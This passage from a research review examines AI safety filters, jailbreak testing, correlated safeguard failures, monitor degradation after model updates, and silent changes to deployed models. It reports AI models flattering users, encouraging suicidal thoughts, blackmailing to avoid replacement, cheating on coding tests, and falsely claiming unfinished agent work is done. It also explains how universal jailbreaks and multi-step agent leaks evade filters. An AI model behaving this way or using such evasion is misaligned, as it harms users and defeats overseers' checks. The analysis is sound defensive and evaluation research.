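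Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38% and reports an 87% drop. When the same researchers retested a first-generation system, it refused only 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that rate is about 32%.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, retested | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
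| Single classifier for prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The final system has the lowest rate of these vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the final system were no better than the first generation, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different Claude models, and some used different questions and rewards. The large saving in computing power is much better established than the gain in security.

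### Independent tests

Anthropic designed, ran and graded these tests. Independent results are less favourable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It also found clear progress. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break those of another system released six months later. The institute attributes such progress to added layers of safeguards, including Constitutional Classifiers, but the comparison can't separate the effect of filters from that of better safety training.

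A universal jailbreak may therefore exist even though no attacker found one in about 1,700 hours of Anthropic's tests. Cunningham and colleagues themselves report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, after considerable effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Filters seem to make attacks take more time and effort, but they don't rule them out.

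In data from a public competition, the institute also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Howe and colleagues had found that larger safety-trained models resisted attacks better, but they compared models within one family. The institute concludes that, across companies, the effort put into defences matters more than general ability.

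### When layers miss the same things

The case for using several layers of protection depends on the layers failing at different times. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which enough independent layers reduce the probability of failure to one in ten billion. The same layers would reduce it far less if one unusual request could defeat them all.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of a set of hostile requests, and a filter would miss harmful answers to 5% of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, a harmful answer gets past the filter for 0.1% of the requests (0.02 × 0.05). If the model's 2% all fall within the filter's 5%, the filter misses every harmful answer the model gives, and the rate stays at 2%. The filter could still catch 95% of harmful answers in its own tests. The errors might overlap like this if the model's safety training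 and the filter's training data both neglected the same language.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that fail at rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs:

P(both fail) = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. In the example, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the combined failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

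*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for filters that approve or block the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. When one of these judges was combined with 174 fixed text-matching rules, the combination missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

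An operator who already has one AI judge may gain more from a crude set of rules than from a second judge. When escalating an action to a human counted as a miss, adding the rules to groups of three judges caught 86 more cases in total, while adding a fourth judge caught 22 more. The rules had an advantage because their developers had adjusted them using some of the same test cases. On a set of unfamiliar actions, the rules missed 52.9%. Nobody was trying to evade the filters in these tests, so an attacker who knew the rules could get past them much more often.

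Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe and an external classifier together stopped more attacks than two external classifiers did. The probe's scores on attacks were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other.

Alotaibi and Ahmed got a more discouraging result when they tested seven safeguards around 7-billion-parameter models. They couldn't show that any two safeguards failed independently. No pair's correlation was clearly different from 0.62, the correlation between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. Much of the overlap in failures arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. These correlations can't be used directly in the formula because the attack used different prompts against each safeguard.

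Adding safeguards also increases false alarms, since any one of them can block a harmless request. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from the safeguards' individual rates that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts. It refused 83%, although they had set four of the seven safeguards to block only 1% of ordinary instructions.

### Small models as filters

Filters check a lot of traffic, so developers usually make them much smaller than the models they guard. This reintroduces small-model fragility into a system built around a large model. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones resisted attacks better at the same rate of false alarms, but they still moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Haiku to save computing power. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of size varies by task.

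In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the strength of an 8-billion-parameter guard model depended heavily on the attack. With the guard in place, one type of automated attack succeeded 3% of the time, and another succeeded 19% of the time with only a thirtieth of the search budget. One of their probes separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the prompts written to evade it.

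*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly concludes that both probes and language-model classifiers still have difficulty with inputs unlike their training data. The problem may get worse as the guarded model improves. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a stronger model may be able to converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Upgrading the model but not its filter could then make the whole system easier to attack.

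### Filters after a model update

A filter that uses a model's internal activations has another weakness, because updating the model changes those activations. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They then shifted the embeddings by increasing amounts without retraining the classifier.

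They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier's AUC started at 0.85 to 0.90 and barely changed while the shift, σ, was below 0.01, but fell to about 0.5 once σ passed 0.02. The classifier made 72% of its errors with over 80% confidence, so an operator who monitored only confidence could miss the failure.

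The threshold is less alarming than it looks. Sahoo and colleagues describe a σ of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1 degree. In their main simulation, though, random noise of that size goes into every one of the embedding's 896 numbers. The noise then has a total length of

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

compared with 1 for the embedding itself, which means a rotation of about 31 degrees. In another version they added the same vector to every embedding and again reported a collapse at the largest shift. That is surprising, because such a shift moves every score by nearly the same amount and should hardly affect the ranking.

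Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one had 0.6 billion, so size could explain the difference. Above all, the simulation can't show how often production filters fail, because no real update took place. They list the size of real shifts as one of the critical unknowns.

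Tests with real model updates give more mixed results. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while updating models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. Rounding the weights to fewer digits lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about 14% it left the probe with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for private information were affected most. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast in a 3-billion-parameter model, where fine-tuning lowered the AUC of standard probes by about 0.08 to 0.10. To repair the damage, Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without any new labelled examples, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

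A filter can stop working as intended while its AUC stays the same, because AUC measures only the order of the scores. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores and the operator sets the threshold so that the filter flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the order stays the same, but the filter now flags 15% of harmless prompts.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, by Shire and Kim (2026), reports a very similar result from 18 tests on publicly released model updates. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test the rate fell by at least half, which made the filter more permissive than its operator intended. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back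 to its target in all nine tests from the study's first phase.

Cunningham and colleagues fitted the production probe to the model it guards, so their results don't show how it would perform after that model is updated. In their two-stage design, extra false alarms from the probe would first send more exchanges to the second stage, which would take more compute, while a more permissive probe would let harmful exchanges skip that stage. A separate text-only classifier doesn't depend on the model's activations, but an update can still change the kind of text it has to judge.

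### What content filters miss

The constitutions in Anthropic's tests cover content related to weapons. A filter built this way isn't designed to block wrong answers, such as when Claude Haiku 4.5 said that 5+8=13 was incorrect. To catch that error, the filter would have to solve the problem itself, and a small filter will often be worse at this than the model it checks. Filters may also cover only some kinds of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute found much weaker defences outside biological misuse, and systems sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

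Flattery is even harder to recognise from one exchange. "Your business plan is excellent" may be an honest judgement or an attempt to please. To tell which, a filter would need to assess the plan, or compare the answer with what the model tells someone who dislikes the plan.

Filters can also miss changes of persona, because each message may be acceptable on its own even when the character has changed completely. A filter with rules about self-harm might have blocked the message in which Llama 3.3 70B encouraged suicidal thoughts, but it would probably have let through the earlier messages in which the model moved away from its usual role.

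Agents can also do harm through a series of ordinary actions. Suppose an agent exports a customer list, compresses the file, uploads it to a shared folder and then makes the folder public. Each step is routine in many jobs, but together they leak the customers' data. The filters in Yang's study received only the text of one proposed action at a time, so they could not connect such steps. To do so, a filter would need a record of the agent's earlier actions and the user's instructions.

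## How deployed systems change over time

A researcher who downloads a small model can run exactly the same weights years later, but a commercial service can change while keeping the same name. Its operator may retrain the model, rewrite its system instructions, adjust a filter or introduce a fault in the serving software. Experiments on small models leave out this kind of drift, so the evidence comes from tests of live services and companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

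### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In mid-2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

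Fewer programs worked in June because the newer version wrapped its code in marks that chat windows use for display but that aren't valid Python. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The June version's code was better, but most of its answers would have failed if a company had fed them straight into other software.

The prime-number result is also doubtful. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that the first version of the study tested only prime numbers. It reports that when composite numbers were tested, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". It concludes that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of a loss of ability.

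The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the study, which added 500 composite numbers. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because about two thirds of the composite numbers in the range it used are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, so the March model's score doesn't prove that it could do more than check the last digit.

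Other changes are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed between versions, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when the researchers ran each version twice. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

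*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the fall in working programs as a change that happened without a new version. That is a mistake, because the study that measured the fall compared two labelled versions. The study shows how much an update can change, but not that OpenAI changed a model without saying so.

### Monitoring log-probabilities

Detecting an unannounced change requires testing the same model name repeatedly, which is expensive with ordinary benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a cheaper way in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. An API is the interface through which other software uses a model. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer, so a single token of output carries a lot of information.

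The researchers send the one-letter prompt "x" many times and ask for one token in reply. The log-probabilities vary slightly even if nothing has changed, partly because the server processes other people's requests at the same time. The test therefore compares averages from two batches of requests:

S = average over tokens of |ā₁ − ā₂|

Here ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's average log-probability in the first and second batch. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 on Monday and −0.7, −1.2 and −3.4 on Tuesday. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so S is 0.3. To test whether chance could explain a value this large, the researchers shuffle the responses between the two batches many times and count how often S is at least as large.

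In tests on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by a particular provider) from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which made up most of the sample but also changed more often. The three changes to closed models were the only ones found at OpenAI, xAI and Azure in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, about four times the rate. Even when a model's weights are published, a host can round them differently or change the software that runs them.

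The live monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory tests. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.0, meaning that token probabilities had typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but changes below these thresholds could have gone unnoticed. The method also works only where the API returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

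### Silent updates and their disclosure

A suspected change is less of a problem if the provider explains it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users but is not publicly disclosed. A new filter or new system instructions can therefore be a silent update even if the weights stay the same.

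All nine developers offer dated or versioned model names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. Eight keep public release notes. These cover launches and prices much better than changes in behaviour, which only three or four developers document (the paper gives both figures).

Seven developers publish safety measurements, but none lets outsiders confirm that they are using the model it measured. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Its API offers a version dated 7 August 2025, but the report doesn't specify which dated version its results cover. No developer with a public chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot is running. Six of the nine developers also have terms of service that restrict independent benchmarking or could be read that way.

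The audit measures disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence that a model changed. One person did the scoring, although a co-author later checked the evidence. Some of the paper's best examples are changes that the developer disclosed. DeepSeek put out ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months and listed them all in its public notes. A customer who never read those notes would still have been using a series of different models.

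Providers could technically disclose more about the models they run. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later request exactly the same version.

### One model name, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* how much a system's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. They tested GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through the API and on the ChatGPT website, in 14 scenarios where another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Each of the 56 conversations ran for 20 turns. Graders marked good behaviour, such as disagreeing or recommending outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

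In August 2025, the API model "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By early October, it showed about ten times as much good behaviour as bad. The August results came from SpiralBench, while Kirgis and colleagues ran the later test, reusing SpiralBench's prompts. GPT-4o scored about the same in both tests, so a difference in testing probably didn't cause the reversal. The name "gpt-5-chat-latest" referred only to the latest version, so OpenAI was free to replace the model behind it.

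Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it recommended outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and the website did slightly worse. OpenAI's documentation presents these API models as a way to test the website's models. If the weights are the same, something else in the system must account for the gap. An API test could therefore make a chatbot look more or less dangerous than it is.

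### The smallest change a test can detect

The reversal between August and October was too large to miss, but most changes are probably smaller. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a measure of drift needs a stated resolution, the smallest change it can reliably detect.

Suppose a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With n answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is

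√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 1,000 answers in each sample, the standard error is about 0.36 percentage points, so the observed difference of 0.5 points could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each, the standard error is about 0.11 points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. A study with 1,000 answers that reports no change may therefore have missed a doubling of the rate.

Kaplan recommends that testers first compare two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. They then test models they have deliberately changed by known amounts, to learn how small a change the test can detect. If a later test finds nothing, they can state how large a change it might have missed. According to Kaplan, no study of deployed models in his review reports the smallest change it could detect, though Chen and colleagues came closest by running the same version twice. Chauvin and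 colleagues, whom he doesn't discuss, did measure their method's sensitivity, but on small models.

Kaplan tried this on two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters and could detect shifts of a few percentage points. The 9-billion-parameter model can reason before it answers. When it did, training on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful left its answers looking no worse than those of a copy trained on good advice. Without reasoning, its misalignment rose steadily with the share of harmful advice. An operator who turns reasoning down to save money could therefore expose drift that earlier tests missed, without changing the weights. It is unknown whether this also happens in large models.

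### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

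A change of weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 points. If feedback counts for 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points. Training would then favour flattery, although neither signal had changed.

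OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It lists several other changes in the same update, including better use of memory, and says each had looked beneficial on its own. It hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects.

The tests before release missed the problem partly because none of them measured sycophancy specifically. The general tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the trial partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so flattery could raise the model's score there, as it had in training. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

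OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the system instructions to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone testing GPT-4o every day during this period could have tested three configurations under one name. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since said it will treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release.

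New instructions can also cause trouble without retraining. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with altered system instructions. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Company statements on long conversations

Later in 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI says parts of the safety training degrade, but the weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the training's influence on the answers must weaken instead.

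The statement shows that the kind of drift Lu and colleagues produced in open models also occurs in a commercial service with filters in place. It doesn't include a failure rate or a cause, so we can't tell from it whether the large model drifts less than small ones, or whether it drifts for the same reason.

OpenAI has since described an updated GPT-5 as more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further updates for cases where signs of risk appear gradually, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*.

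Kirgis and colleagues offer some independent support. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o recommended outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that. ChatGPT-5 recommended it increasingly often, with a peak near the end. The two models' averages over the whole conversation were almost the same, so a single score would not have shown the improvement. Their tests stopped at 20 turns, but many real conversations are much longer.

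### Serving faults

A service can also get worse when nobody has tried to change the model's behaviour. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems overlapped. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ, 2025).

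The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted the output of several models from 25 August. The third came from a hidden error in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. This error disrupted the step that picks the most likely next tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Some users had serious problems while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted one another. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, first reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

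Outside tests would probably have missed the first fault in its early weeks. If it affected 0.8% of requests at random, a tester who sent 100 requests would have had a 45% chance of never seeing it. Hourly monitoring collects 24 responses a day, and there is about an 18% chance that at least one came from the wrong server, but a single odd response would barely change the average.

Users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. An outsider would have found it very hard to tell the two explanations apart, since under both, some users would get worse answers at some times.

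None of these faults involved training or the size of the model. Nobody could have predicted them from work on small models, beyond the general point that damage to a model's calculations can change its output.

### Predicting failure rates in production

Companies would prefer to find such problems before release, but pre-release tests can differ from real use. In 2026, OpenAI described an example involving an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use within the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring.

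Researchers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. In deployment simulation, they take a past conversation, remove the last answer and have the new model write another. A judge then counts the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The researchers made their predictions for GPT-5.4 without knowing the outcome, and applied the method to the other three releases after the fact. The method did much better than simpler predictions for failures whose frequency had changed by at least half.

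This requires private conversations that outsiders can't see. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether a public collection could take their place. The collection, WildChat, contains a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll, who work with OpenAI's data, had five of the company's models write new final answers for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure with the rates in real use.

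The predictions were off by a factor of about 3 to 4 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. If the method predicts 100 failures per million conversations, the true number would probably be between about 9 and 1,100. These estimates are rough, but they can separate a common failure from a very rare one. The average error grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 when the judge couldn't see the models' private reasoning, which is encouraging for outsiders without access to that reasoning.

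Predictions were worst for six kinds of failure linked to agents, which carry out tasks with tools. These failures include lying about tools, saying unfinished work is complete and promising to do things in the background. The average error for the six was about 37 times as large as for the rest. Most predictions were close, so a few extreme misses may account for much of that gap. At least one case among the six was predicted well, since GPT-5.1's habit of using web search as a calculator appeared at about the same rate as in real use.

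WildChat conversations rarely involve tools, and about two thirds of those in the sample have at most two user messages. The method also replaces only the last answer, so earlier models wrote the rest of the conversation. If a new model tends to drift because each of its answers influences the next, that drift cannot build up in the simulation.

### Separating causes from outside

Chishti and colleagues point out that a change in a service's behaviour could come from new weights, new safety policies, changes to the serving system or chance. Their own test shows how hard these causes are to tell apart. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next, and they suspected a silent change to the infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and a model that makes such an error in one run out of five will still avoid it in four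 runs 41% of the time.

Larger samples can rule out chance as the cause of a change, but not the other causes. Between March and June 2023, the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. With a well-known jailbreak added, it fell from 78% to 31%. Chen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer, but retraining the model could have produced the same numbers. Whether the safety layer or the model changed matters to a customer who gets the model from another host, because hosts can run different filters. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Azure filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API doesn't.

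Providers often don't disclose what changed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. With an open-weight model, a tester could run the published weights and compare the results with the host's, which would show whether the host's version differs, though not necessarily why. With a closed model, a tester can at least run the same test on an unchanging open model. If the open model's score also changes, the problem is probably in the test or its judge.

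Outsiders also can't observe a closed model without the layers its operator adds, such as filters and safety instructions. Using the API instead of the website may remove some of them, but the operator decides which ones remain. This makes live services weak evidence on whether failures in small models carry over to large ones. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model refuses fewer harmful requests as a conversation gets longer, while a commercial service running a larger model keeps refusing. The larger model may be steadier, a filter may be blocking its worst answers, or the operator may be repeating the safety instructions every few messages. The company could find out by switching off one layer at a time, which its customers can't do.

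## Small-model findings tested in larger training pipelines

A few research teams have tested a finding or remedy from one model size at another, or with more of the training that commercial models receive. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether results carry over, although most of them changed something besides size.

### Training on stories about AI

The internet contains many stories about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model behave worse. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, such as news reports and film plots, in which an AI faces a temptation and either behaves well or gives in to it. These documents made up about 1% of the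 training text.

The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned. Some questions came from articles and others from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the article questions, but not those in the textbook questions.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
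|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of training on stories of well-behaved AIs lasted through post-training, which used example answers and direct preference optimisation and included some safety data. With system instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

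In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same idea on a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model whose parameter count is undisclosed. Midtraining is a stage between ordinary text prediction and post-training, in which the model still learns from plain documents. One run used 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second used 230,000 documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third skipped midtraining. All three models were then trained to reason, using example answers and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers.

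The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or weakened the effect of the documents. The experiment therefore shows how well the effect survives reasoning training, but not what RLHF would do to it.

The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the gaps were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The two models trained on documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The model trained on good examples did better in a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the one trained on bad examples did better on questions about difficult moral trade-offs. Both did at least as well as the model with no documents. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly in tests of agents, which included programming tasks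 that a model could pass only by cheating.

OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model. That would explain why stories of misbehaving AIs sometimes helped.

The weaker effect can't be attributed to size alone. Tice and colleagues' models were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 16 times as many as OpenAI's models were. They also had different post-training and weren't given the agent tests, so the effect might have been just as narrow in these smaller models. Giving a 6.9-billion-parameter model the same reasoning training and tests as OpenAI's would help to show whether size explains the difference.

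### When later training conflicts with the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on models of several sizes. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that ignores price, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. After midtraining on one of these sets, each model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The researchers then tested it on cases where the motives led to different choices.

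In GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, behaviour depended on the training documents. The model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. These rates fell to 13% and 46% when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 later examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, even though each model had learned its original motive from 190 million tokens of documents. Models of 12 and 27 billion parameters were also sensitive to conflicting examples.

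The charter model now mostly chose the cheapest crew, but it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so ordinary questions would not have revealed the change.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34% when the model then learned from example answers, but by only 8% when it was then trained with reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

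This fits OpenAI's result, but Anthropic has had more success. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved alignment even in tests very unlike the documents. Training on prompts similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail but didn't improve results on a separate alignment assessment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same later fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had trained on first.

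These results are compatible if documents work best when later training supports them. Baines and colleagues reach a similar view from their experiments and note that in Anthropic's work, post-training fully brings out the intended character. OpenAI's reasoning training was not designed to do this. Neither OpenAI nor Baines and colleagues included RLHF, so it is still unclear whether RLHF would reinforce or override the documents. Baines and colleagues ran most combinations only once, so the exact percentages could change with another run.

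### Shared patterns of error

Small models' ordinary mistakes in mathematics are a good guide to those of large models from the same family. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the mistakes into types, ranked the types by frequency, and compared the rankings with those of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

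They measured agreement by the Spearman correlation, which depends on how far each type moves between two rankings. With n types and a move of d places for each:

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n · (n² − 1))

A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and a correlation of about 0 means that they are unrelated. The three small Qwen models together had a correlation of 0.91 with the 72-billion-parameter model, and the small Llama models had a correlation of 0.88 with the large Llama model. At these correlations, a type of mistake typically moved only two or three places in the ranking of 20. Between families the correlations were 0.46 and 0.43, so a type typically moved about six places, compared with about eight for unrelated rankings.

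All the models answered the same questions and the same model labelled their mistakes, so neither the questions nor the labelling can explain why agreement was so much better within a family. Wu and colleagues say a plausible explanation is that models in a family share design choices, tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and training data, but that nobody has established the cause. Murray and colleagues' results on Tülu 3 support this explanation, since its three sizes learned the same accidental habits from the same data.

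The correlation compares only how the types of mistake rank by frequency. Suppose a small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and a large one gets 50 wrong, and each type of mistake makes up the same share of both totals. The correlation would be perfect, but if 30% of the mistakes were arithmetic slips, the small model would make 120 of them and the large one 15. A developer could use the small model to decide which mistakes to look for in the large one, but not to estimate how many there will be.

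Wu and colleagues used the pattern to improve the large model's answers by adding examples of the small models' mistakes, each with a critique, to its prompt. Qwen2.5-72B then solved 84.0% of problems on the MATH test, compared with 80.5% when the prompt contained five fixed examples of correct answers. The gain is modest, but the large model needed no further training.

### Remedies on models up to 4.7 times larger

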